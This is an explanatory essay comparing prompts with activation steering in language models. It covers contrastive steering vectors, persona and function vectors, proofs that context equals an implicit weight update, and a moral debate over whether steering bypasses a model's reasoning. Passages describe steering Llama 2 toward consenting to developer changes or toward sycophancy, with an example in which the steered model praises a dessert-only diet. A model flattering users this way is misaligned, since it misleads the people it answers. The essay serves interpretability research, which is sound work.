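# Prompts and activation steering as the same kind of internal change in language models

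## How prompts and steering vectors act on a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The two main ways to change a trained model's behavior without retraining it are changing the prompt and activation steering. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, arguments and the question. In activation steering, an engineer leaves the text alone and edits the numbers the model computes while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector.

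Prompts and steering vectors change the same activations in a language model. This may undermine the moral objection that steering bypasses the model's reasoning. Whether it does depends partly on how the two methods work.

### From a question to an answer

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a study of which activations make good steering vectors, includes the example question "What is one calming evening habit?" The model first splits the question into about seven tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose inner workings Meta has made available to researchers, each list has 4,096 entries.

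The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer adds something to each token's list and hands the result on. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and an activation is the state of that list for one token at one layer. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the activation *h* of a token:

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h* and the activations of all earlier tokens)

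*h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

Attention is the only step at which information moves from one token to another. The layer computes three shorter lists from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update the token "habit", it compares the query of "habit" with the keys of "habit" and every earlier token, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It turns these scores into shares that add up to one and blends the values in those proportions. After one more multiplication, it adds the blend to the activation of "habit". Information about the earlier tokens "calming" and "evening" can reach "habit" this way, but information about later tokens cannot.

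The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, handles each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a large table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another table. The tables in the embedding, the attention step and the MLP are the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of these numbers. They are set during training, and prompts don't change them.

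After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "Read" or "Stretch", appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

### What an instruction changes

Adding an instruction before the question, such as "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style" (also from Ye and colleagues' example), leaves the model's weights and the embedding of "habit" unchanged. The instruction first affects "habit" in the first layer's attention step, which now has more tokens to draw on and so adds a different blend to the activation. The MLP then works on this slightly altered activation. In the second layer, attention draws on the instruction again, this time using activations that the instruction has already altered. These differences build up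 through the layers, and by the end of the prompt the next-token scores favour an answer with emojis. Every token of the answer can also draw on the instruction, as long as the instruction stays in the text.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a paper on making steering imitate prompting, writes this as an equation. Take some text that the model produced under an instruction, and compute its activations twice, with the instruction in front and without it. Then

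activation with the instruction = activation without it + Δ

Δ is the prompt-induced shift. The paper separates the total shift accumulated up to a given layer from the instruction's local contribution at that layer. The equation holds for any prompt, because any two lists of numbers of equal length have a difference. It does not imply that Δ is simple or that it is the same for every token.

Examples in a prompt act on the model in the same way as instructions. One of Ye and colleagues' prompts contains two short exchanges in which the assistant mentions its dog, then breaks off at "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". The prompt contains no instruction to talk about dogs, but the examples make "dog" the obvious next word. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples or information in the prompt, without changing the weights. How it works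 is still an open research question, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations*, which compares ways to adapt a model after training.

### What a steering vector changes

Steering replaces an activation *h* with

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activation of a chosen token at a chosen layer, *v* is the steering vector, a list of the same length as *h*, and *α* is a number that sets the strength. A negative *α* reverses the direction of the change. To make the model use emojis, an engineer would find a *v* associated with emoji-heavy answers, run the model on only the question about evening habits, and add *αv* at, say, layer 15. The later layers then process *h′* exactly as they would any other activation. Attention in those layers carries the effect to later tokens, so editing even one token can affect the whole answer.

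Researchers differ in which tokens they edit. Ye and colleagues add the vector only while the model generates its answer, not while it processes the prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define steering as an addition at every token of the prompt and the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which studies models that give in to a user's mistaken suggestion, makes the edit only at the last token of the prompt.

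Mishra and colleagues' notation makes it easy to see where each method gets in. They treat the model as a function *F* that computes the activation *r* of token number *i* from three things, namely the activations of the earlier tokens, the current token *s*, and the weights Θ:

*r*ᵢ = *F*(*r*₍earlier₎, *s*ᵢ; Θ)

A prompt changes the tokens, and through them the earlier activations. Retraining changes the parameters Θ. Steering adds the scaled vector *αv* to the function's output and leaves the function and its input text unchanged, although from the next token onwards the steered activations are also among the inputs. Ostermann and colleagues compare retraining to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point of a path through it, and steering to deflecting the path along the way.

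### The moral claim

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to stop smoking. She can show him the figures on lung cancer, or she can use a hypothetical treatment that stimulates his brain until the craving fades. Showing him the figures engages his reasoning, because he can weigh and reject them, while the stimulation bypasses it and works regardless of what he thinks. Most people would think the stimulation needs more justification, at the very least his consent, even if he ends up equally healthy either way.

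Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation instead of through the person's motor system. They are describing a mechanism and draw no moral conclusion from it. Bradley and Saad (2025) make a moral argument about similar interventions in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, a philosophical paper about wrongs that developers might do to AI systems that merit moral consideration. Their main example is Emma, a fictional computer emulation of a human brain. When Emma starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company that runs her deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing because such interventions "short-circuit her normal belief-forming processes", and a footnote to the passage cites research on editing the internals of language models, including steering. Because Emma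 has a human mind by stipulation, the case supports only a conditional claim about systems that form beliefs in something like the way she does.

Less formal discussions contain other comparisons. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering to an intrusive thought. A commenter under it compares steering a model without its consent to drugging a person. Someone objects in reply that drugs change how the brain runs in general and do not insert particular contents. By this argument, no drug makes people believe that they have a certain name or talk about rabbits in every conversation, whereas a steering vector can be that specific. fiora starlight defends the comparison with drugs, answering that the parallels in dosage and consent still hold. If the objection is right about drugs, though, steering may be more troubling than drugging, because it can target a single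 belief.

Words, like electrodes, can bypass a person's reasons rather than engage them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), which is about AI's influence on people, argues that many outside influences can change a person's view without undermining their autonomy, but that digital rhetoric tends to undermine it. Prompts also vary in how far they engage reasons. "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style" is an order that gives the model no reason to follow it, while "the reader is six and likes pictures" comes closer to giving a reason. So the claim at issue has to be the narrow one that steering bypasses reasons in a way that *some* prompts do not.

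The claim matters only if language models can respond to reasons, which is in dispute. Behaviour alone will not easily settle the question. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a study of whether persuading an AI agent on one topic alters its later work on unrelated tasks, warns that an agent may express agreement without any change in whatever guides its decisions.

### The argument from shared mechanism

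The reply to the moral claim is that prompts and steering vectors are fundamentally the same kind of thing. No published work seems to make this argument in full. The version here is a reconstruction from claims that researchers make separately and mostly for engineering purposes.

1. A prompt and a steering vector both change a model's behaviour by changing its activations.
2. Researchers often make steering vectors out of the activations that prompts produce.
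3. When a model learns from a prompt, the effect resembles a change of its weights.
4. So prompting and steering do not differ in kind.
5. So the charge of bypassing reasons cannot mark steering as morally worse than prompting.

Premise 1 follows from the account of the model given above, but it is very weak. A careful argument, a typing error and a page of gibberish all change activations, so the premise identifies only what steering has in common with every possible input. A stronger comparison requires measurements inside models, which can show whether the shifts from a prompt and from a vector are similar in size, in direction and in how they vary from token to token.

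The evidence for premise 2 is how researchers build their vectors. In the sycophancy paper, for example, they write each question in a set twice, once neutrally and once with a user's wrong suggestion added. They record the activation at the last token of both versions, subtract the neutral one from the other, and average the differences over the questions. The resulting vector is the average change in activation caused by adding a wrong suggestion to the prompt. They then pick the layer and the strength, positive or negative, that most raise the right answer's score over the suggested wrong one on a separate set of questions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also builds its vectors from two contrasting sets of inputs. Premise 2 is qualified with "often" because Ostermann and colleagues also describe vectors that come from an optimisation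 procedure or a learned dictionary of features.

Even if a steering vector is derived from a model's responses to an argument, adding the vector may not amount to giving the model that argument. Suppose a doctor shows a hundred patients figures on lung cancer, records how their brains respond, averages the recordings, and uses an electrode to reproduce the average in another patient's brain. The stimulation was derived from an argument, but the doctor does not seem to have given this patient one.

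Premise 3 rests on mathematical proofs about whether altered weights can replace the context in front of a question and still give the same output. If such weights exist, there is less reason to think that prompts only give a model material to work on while steering changes the model itself. Premise 3 compares prompting with retraining and doesn't cover steering, but steering is also a change of weights, for as long as it lasts, when it adds the same *αv* at every token after a given layer. This has exactly the same effect as adding *αv* to that layer's bias, a list of weights that the layer adds to each activation regardless of the text. An engineer can add a bias to a model that lacks one.

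Researchers' classifications differ on step 4. *On representation steering* (2025), a set of technical notes, lists prompting and steering vectors side by side as ways to steer a model. Ostermann and colleagues go further, defining adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements and treating the mechanism as secondary. Yet they also call steering a distinct paradigm, and *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) makes the usual distinction that prompts act on a model's internal computations indirectly and steering acts on them directly. These labels won't settle step 4, but proofs about which internal states prompts can produce might help. Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions they regard as practical, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the internal state of a steered model. Experiments that combine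 examples in the prompt with steering are also relevant, since they can show whether the two effects add up as if they were one quantity.

Even if step 4 holds for activations, step 5 needs a further premise. The doctor's figures and her electrode both change how the patient's neurons fire. If a shared mechanism at that level were enough to erase the difference between engaging and bypassing, it would erase it for humans too, and hardly anyone who uses the argument would accept that. Its defender has to add that in a language model, unlike in a person, no higher-level difference separates taking in a consideration from being pushed. Whether that is true is partly a philosophical question about what weighing a consideration consists in, and partly an experimental one. A model that could examine and reject what a prompt offers, but could not do so with an added vector, would show such a difference.

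## How steering vectors are built from contrasting prompts

Premise 2 of the argument from shared mechanism is that researchers often build steering vectors from the activations that prompts produce. The standard methods support this premise, but very few of the prompts they use give the model a reason for anything.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built steering vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their recipe, Activation Addition, has four steps:

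1. Pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, token by token, and multiply the result by a chosen strength.
4. Run the model on the user's text, add the result to the activations of the first few tokens at that layer, and let the later layers carry on as usual.

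The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when the vector was absent, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when it was added. Turner and colleagues chose the most striking of three attempts for their showcase examples, but they also ran larger tests. In one, a vector for weddings raised the share of texts containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. They usually searched for a good strength between 3 and 20, so the added change was often several times larger than the difference between the two prompts.

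A single pair is a poor sample. "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and in how often people use them, as well as in sentiment, and the vector contains all of these differences. To reduce the noise, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite this work under the first author's other surname, Rimsky.) Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, with a different answer letter attached at the end. The steering vector is

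*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁻)]

where *a* is the activation at the answer letter, *q*ᵢ is one of the *n* questions, *y*ᵢ⁺ is the letter that shows the desired behaviour and *y*ᵢ⁻ is the other letter.

One question in a set on willingness to be changed tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researchers attach "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, whatever the model would have chosen. Adding the finished vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the compliant answer on 50 new questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. So a vector that makes the model more likely to consent can be built from prompts that give no argument for consenting. The method doesn't always work, since adding the vector for sycophancy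 slightly lowered the sycophancy score.

The single-pair version is now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still widely use the averaged version. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses it to push a model from one word towards another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also uses it, but reads the activations just before the answer and compares each vector with random vectors of the same length.

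### What averaging discards

Suppose an engineer builds a vector for emoji-heavy answers and, unlike the researchers above, uses prompts that give reasons. Suppose also that each activation has only three numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

| "Use emojis, because…" | Activation | "Use no emojis, because…" | Activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reader is six | (5, 3, 2) | the reader is an adult | (1, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 0) |
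| the reader knows little English | (6, 1, 7) | the reader is fluent | (1, 3, 7) | (5, −2, 0) |
| this is a party invitation | (4, 2, 3) | this is a legal notice | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |

The average of the three differences is *v* = (4, 0, 0). Subtraction made the third number 0 because it was the same within each pair. Averaging made the second number 0 because it rose with one reason and fell with another. The first number stayed positive because it went up in every pair. Adding *v* at strength 1 changes an activation of (2, 5, 1) to (6, 5, 1).

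Averaging each column first and then subtracting gives the same vector, (5, 2, 4) − (1, 2, 4) = (4, 0, 0), which is why researchers call it a difference-in-means vector. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the pairing therefore doesn't affect the vector. The engineer could shuffle the right-hand prompts, or run all six in a different order, and get the same result. Nobody could recover the sentences from (4, 0, 0), because many other sets of prompts would produce the same three numbers, including sets that contain no reasons.

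Steering a model with the vector (4, 0, 0) adds no words to its context, unlike the prompt "the reader is six", which the model can attend to at every new token of its answer.

The reasons don't always cancel out. If all three had been about children, the second number might have gone up each time, and the vector might have been (4, 2, 0). Averaging keeps whatever is constant across the set, whether or not the engineer wanted it. *AutoLexSteer* warns that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, so the vector may encode those differences instead of the intended concept.

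In real models the cancellation is large. Braun built steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat by averaging the differences within each of 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. If all the differences in a set pointed the same way, their average length would equal the length of the steering vector. In the sets that gave the most effective vectors, the differences were on average about twice as long as the vector, and in the least effective sets they were more than four times as long. Some of what cancels is presumably trivial, such as whether the answer letter was A or B.

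Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, which used attached answers, explicit instructions, five worked examples, or combinations of these. The cosine similarity between vectors meant to produce the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Yet all seven types had similar effects on average, and each moved roughly a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, though often not the same questions. Since very different prompts work about equally well, it is hard to see such a vector as a stand-in for the particular prompts it came from.

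### Which contrast sets work

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether a set of prompts will yield a useful vector. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of *v*)² / (spread of the positive activations + spread of the negative activations)

The spread is the sum of the variances of the individual numbers. In the emoji example, it is 6 for the left-hand prompts and about 5.3 for the right-hand ones, so the ratio is 16/(6 + 5.3), or about 1.4. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai then made artificial activations containing a direction they had chosen. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well averaging recovered that direction.

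The evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions and the averaging method, but it fits the emoji example. The ratio is high when the prompts on each side affect the activations in much the same way, so these vectors seem to work best when the details of each prompt make little difference. This suggests that the vector may not preserve an argument, since an argument consists of such details.

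### Vectors from the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Unlike the recipes above, theirs uses text written by the model that is to be steered. The model answers the same questions under two instructions, one that calls for a trait and one that calls for its opposite. Another language model then filters out answers that don't fit their instruction. The persona vector is the mean activation on the remaining answers that show the trait, minus the mean on those that show the opposite.

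*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the recipe to models that have not yet learned to act as assistants. For each trait, it uses five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex and 20 questions about what Alex would do. In one pair, one description says Alex wants only to make others suffer, and the other says Alex has "a strong ethical compass". One judge scores the text for the trait, and another scores it for coherence. *PERSONA* (2026) also automates the preparation by having a model write the opposing instructions, questions and scoring rules from a short description of the trait. Vectors for Llama 3 8B still worked well when a small open model wrote the instructions, which is more evidence that the exact wording matters little.

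The filter matters for the moral question, which depends partly on whether the model can reject what it is offered. A model told to be cruel will sometimes refuse. The judge removes those refusals before the averaging step, so the resulting vector represents only the cases in which the model followed the instruction.

Function vectors have a similar filter. To make one, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of examples, such as words followed by their opposites, and kept only the prompts after which the model ranked the correct next answer highest. They then looked for the parts of the attention step that pass on the task. Each layer runs several copies of this step side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The recipe goes as follows:

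1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many example prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
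5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task. The sum is the function vector.

In GPT-J, an older open model, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 attention heads. They used the contrast between good and shuffled prompts only to choose the heads. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs, with nothing subtracted. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right across six tasks, and adding the vector raised this to 57.5%. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

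The method is still in use. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) selects heads the same way, using 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the idea to models that also process images.

Lists of examples come closest of all these prompts to giving reasons, because they are evidence about what the user wants. If a list pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", the model can infer that it should give opposites, and a pair that doesn't fit could count against that inference. Adding the function vector gives the model the task without the examples that serve as evidence for it.

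### Vectors that don't come from contrasting prompts

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) builds steering vectors without opposed prompts. It takes the mean activation on texts with a desired property and subtracts the mean activation on a sample of the model's training data.

A steering vector can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from an activation whether, say, a statement is true. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so an engineer can use its weights as a steering vector. Braun describes experiments with a model trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers used probes to find directions corresponding to the state of the board, then added or subtracted those directions to change the model's predicted moves.

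A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers try to identify what each entry represents, then steer with the one they want. Ostermann and colleagues report that in one evaluation, steering with these entries worked less well than steering with difference-in-means vectors, though later work has improved results by choosing entries more carefully.

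Steering vectors found by optimisation have the weakest connection to prompts, because the method doesn't need a prompt that has the same effect. Braun describes work from 2022 in which researchers started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step until adding them to GPT-2's activations made it produce a chosen sentence almost perfectly.

### Does a vector from prompts act like a prompt?

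Suppose an engineer uses optimisation to find a vector that makes a model write emojis, and gets (4, 0, 0), the same vector that the six prompts produced. The model computes exactly the same thing whichever of the two she adds. If a vector's origin decided whether steering bypasses reasons, one addition might bypass them and the other might not, even though nothing in the model differs. So premise 2 can't establish step 4, that prompting and steering do not differ in kind. At most, a vector's origin suggests that it resembles the effect of its prompts, which researchers can check by measuring how closely it matches a prompt's actual effect.

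Two changes may differ in kind even when their effects closely match. Suppose a woman feels relieved to learn that her biopsy is clear, and a company studies people in her position to develop a drug that produces the same relief. The drug gives her no information about her health and would work just as well if she had cancer. If the hospital called to say it had mixed up the samples, her relief at the news would disappear, while the relief from the drug would remain.

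If a prompt includes "the reader is six", the model can drop the emojis when the user adds that the reader is actually a judge. An engineer who steers with the emoji vector, (4, 0, 0), keeps adding the same numbers after the correction, so the later layers would have to offset them to remove the emojis.

A defender of the argument can reply that a steering vector is less like a mood than this comparison suggests, because it is added partway through the computation and the later layers still process it. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work well when added in the early and middle layers but lose most of their effect in the late ones. They infer that the vector triggers further computation rather than simply writing the answer. The vector may then carry the concept the model would have reasoned from if it had read the prompts. People can also reason from a concept without hearing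 an argument. For example, a smoker who sees a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet may think of cancer, weigh the risk and decide to stop.

This reply works for some vectors. If the contrasting prompts differ in whether the reader is a child, the vector may bring in the idea of a child, and the model could then infer that emojis would help. That would be close to the photograph case. But if the prompts differ in whether the answer has emojis, the vector brings in the conclusion itself and leaves the model nothing to weigh. Most of the recipes above are of this second sort, because they isolate behaviors (saying yes to a change, answering cruelly or giving opposites) rather than reasons for them.

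A steered model can still give reasons for what it says. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat that people should eat only dessert and asked for its opinion. With the sycophancy vector added, the model called this a great idea and said that dessert offers plenty of variety and saves the trouble of cooking a full meal. The vector came from multiple-choice questions on politics and language research, so the model must have come up with these arguments after the vector had pushed it towards agreeing. We can't tell from the answer whether the model started from the concept of pleasing the user and reasoned from there, or rationalised a conclusion that the vector had already fixed.

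## Proofs that context acts like a change of weights

Premise 3 of the argument from shared mechanism is that when a model learns from a prompt, the effect resembles a change to its weights. Researchers have defended a modest version and a bold one. The modest version is an exact mathematical identity that holds for every prompt, whether or not the model learns anything from it. The bold version is that reading examples in a prompt amounts to fine-tuning, or further training, on those examples. Experiments on real language models mostly count against the bold version.

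### Moving a prompt into the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved the identity for a transformer block, which is one attention step followed by an MLP. Take the token "habit" in the question about evening habits. Let *a* be the attention step's output for "habit" when the model reads only the question, and let *a* + *δ* be the output when an instruction to use emojis comes first. So *δ* is the whole difference the instruction makes at this point. The MLP first multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*, so it computes *W*(*a* + *δ*) with the instruction and *Wa* without it.

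Now delete the instruction, and ask whether a different table could make up for the loss. The new table, *W* + Δ*W*, would have to satisfy

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + *δ*)

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves Δ*W a* = *Wδ*. One solution is

Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Here (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ is a table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number in *Wδ* times the *j*-th number in *a*. The divisor ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. Multiplying the solution by *a* gives *Wδ*, as required, because *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖² and cancels the divisor. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as it would have with the instruction, so it gives the same output. The formula fails only when every number in *a* is zero.

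Suppose each activation has just two numbers, with

*W* = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], *a* = (1, 0), *δ* = (0, 1)

where the inner brackets are the rows of the table. With the instruction, the MLP receives *a* + *δ* = (1, 1), and multiplying by *W* gives (1, 2). Without the instruction, *Wδ* is (0, 2) and ‖*a*‖² is 1, so

Δ*W* = [[0, 0], [2, 0]] and *W* + Δ*W* = [[1, 0], [2, 2]]

Multiplying this new table by *a* = (1, 0) also gives (1, 2).

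Such an update is rank-one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list, in this case *a*. Other updates, such as [[0, 5], [2, −7]], would also give (1, 2), because the second number in *a* is 0 and so the second column of Δ*W* makes no difference. Dherin and colleagues choose the update with the smallest sum of squared entries and prove that there is only one. This update has no effect on inputs at right angles to *a*. For example, the old and new tables both turn (0, 1) into (0, 2).

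### From one block to a working model

In a real model, the residual stream also carries the activation past the MLP through a skip connection and adds it to the MLP's output. Changing *W* corrects the MLP's output, but without the instruction the skip connection still carries *a* instead of *a* + *δ*. Suppose the rest of the MLP passes (1, 2) on unchanged. With the instruction, the block's output is (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3). With the new weights and no instruction, it is (1, 0) + (1, 2) = (2, 2). The second output is short by (0, 1), which is *δ*, so Dherin and colleagues add *δ* to the bias at the end of the block.

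Adding a vector to the residual stream is also how engineers steer a model, and Dherin and colleagues remark on the similarity. An engineer who added *δ* straight after the attention step would not need to change any weights, because *a* + *δ* is by definition what the instruction would have produced there. So for one token in one block, there is always a steering vector with the same effect as the prompt. But the engineer would have to run the model on the prompt to find *δ*, and would need a new one for each token and each block.

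An earlier version of the proof left the token's own incoming activation out of what the MLP receives, as Innocenti and Achour (2025) point out in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. Their proof, from December 2025, includes it. It also covers every token position, every block, and the normalisation step that rescales activations before the MLP. The formula keeps its shape:

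Δ*W* = *W*(*g* − *f*)*f*ᵀ / ‖*f*‖²

where *f* is everything the MLP receives without the context and *g* is everything it receives with it. The current version of Dherin and colleagues' paper counts the token's own activation as part of *a*. It also extends the result to a stack of blocks. Once the first block has the right output, the second has the right input, so the same correction works there, and so on to the top.

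Neither proof quite fits models such as Llama and Gemma, which have no bias to which *δ* could be added. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) instead put *δ* in the MLP's last table for Llama and in a list of scaling factors for Gemma. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step they ran the model with the full prompt, recorded its activations, and computed weights that would reproduce them without the prompt. With numbers stored in 32 bits, the altered model picked the same token as the original every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

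### What the identity leaves open

Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, although a change of weights could produce the same output. Similarly, a scale holding 2 kg of apples and 1 kg of pears reads 3 kg. It would give the same reading with only the apples if someone had shifted its zero point by 1 kg, but adding pears doesn't shift the zero point. Dherin and colleagues call the equivalent weight update implicit because the computer never calculates it in normal use. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory one could put the effect of the whole context into the final layer alone. They also warn that the equivalence does not show that the model runs any such learning procedure.

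The derivation works for any *δ*, whatever its source. A *δ* of (0, 1) could come from a good argument for using emojis, placed before the question, or from a meaningless string that happens to have the same effect on the attention step. An engineer could also add (0, 1) directly as a steering vector, with no text before the question. Δ*W* is [[0, 0], [2, 0]] in all three cases, so the formula can't be used to tell reasons from other causes.

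Dherin and colleagues note that the identity holds for any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. Such a model can't follow instructions or pick up a pattern from examples, but every prompt that changes its activations still corresponds to an implicit weight update.

### One update for every token

The update also depends on the token. Suppose that for the next token *a* is (2, 0) and *δ* is again (0, 1). With the instruction, the MLP receives (2, 1), and *W* turns this into (2, 2). The table that worked for "habit", [[1, 0], [2, 2]], turns (2, 0) into (2, 4) rather than (2, 2), so this token needs a different update. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, uses the same weights for every token. Dherin and colleagues take the update's dependence on the token as a sign that, in general, no single fixed update can reproduce a context exactly.

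A fixed update can still be a good approximation. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran a model on many texts with and without an instruction in front and recorded *δ* for each token. They then chose the single vector with the smallest total squared distance from all the *δ*s, which is their average. A difference-in-means vector is computed in almost the same way, and they present this result as an explanation of why averaging works. It explains why the average is the best single vector, but that vector may still be a poor approximation, since *δ*s that point in opposite directions cancel out.

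Mazzawi and colleagues combined the average vector with a fixed change to the weight tables, which they also chose by least squares. They then compared Gemma 3 1B with an instruction in its prompt to the altered model without the instruction.

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed update |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
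| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Looking up entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

It isn't clear why accuracy drops so much more on capitals than on translations. The invented dictionary gives a better idea of what the fixed update lacks. Mazzawi and colleagues report that accuracy fell significantly when they worded the lookup question differently from the examples used to compute the update. A person with a dictionary can look up a word however the question is worded, but the fixed update seems to have stored something closer to the answers to one form of question.

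*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) describes a conversion in the opposite direction, from weight updates to "steering prompts", with almost no loss of accuracy. These are numbers rather than text, averaged over a set of examples, and the model adds them at every token position. The result therefore links weight changes to steering vectors and provides little evidence about ordinary text prompts.

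### The claim that models run gradient descent

The bold version of premise 3 is older than the identity. In 2022, three groups of researchers argued that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, the standard way to train a model. In gradient descent, a program measures the model's errors on some examples and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces them. (Other researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian updating, in which the prompt shifts the model's estimate of which task it faces.)

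The clearest result is about linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight line to data. Suppose a prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what goes with 3. A program that predicts *w* times the input and starts with *w* = 0 is too low by 2 on one example and by 4 on the other. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent changes *w* by

0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 2 = 1

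so the new prediction for 3 is 3. The right answer is 6, and further steps would bring the prediction closer to it.

A simplified attention step can reach the same prediction without storing any *w*. It multiplies the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, to get scores of 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by its matching value, 2 or 4, to get 6 and 24. Finally, it adds these to get 30 and scales the total by 0.1, which gives 3 again.

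Von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that this match is exact for linear attention with suitable weights. Linear attention uses the raw scores without scaling them to add up to one. When they trained attention-only models on simple regression tasks, the models either behaved very much like gradient descent or learned the weights that the proof uses.

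Akyürek and colleagues gave a different construction, which also covers methods that solve a regression problem directly instead of step by step. Dai and colleagues made the claim closest to premise 3. Their mathematics again assumed linear attention, but they tested large GPT models on language tasks and concluded that in-context learning works as implicit fine-tuning.

A model that could run gradient descent with the right weights may never learn those weights in training. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that such algorithms need specific weights, and that the evidence for models learning them comes from training on random regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) base their critique on this difference in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient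 Descent?* They calculate that in a model the size of LLaMA 7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero. The real LLaMA 7B has far fewer entries near zero. The construction also contains a factor that depends on the number of examples in the prompt and becomes infinite when there are none.

Their other objection is that language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, but order makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages the errors over all the examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its predictions varied much more than those of models they had fine-tuned on the same examples. This was true even of training methods in which order can matter.

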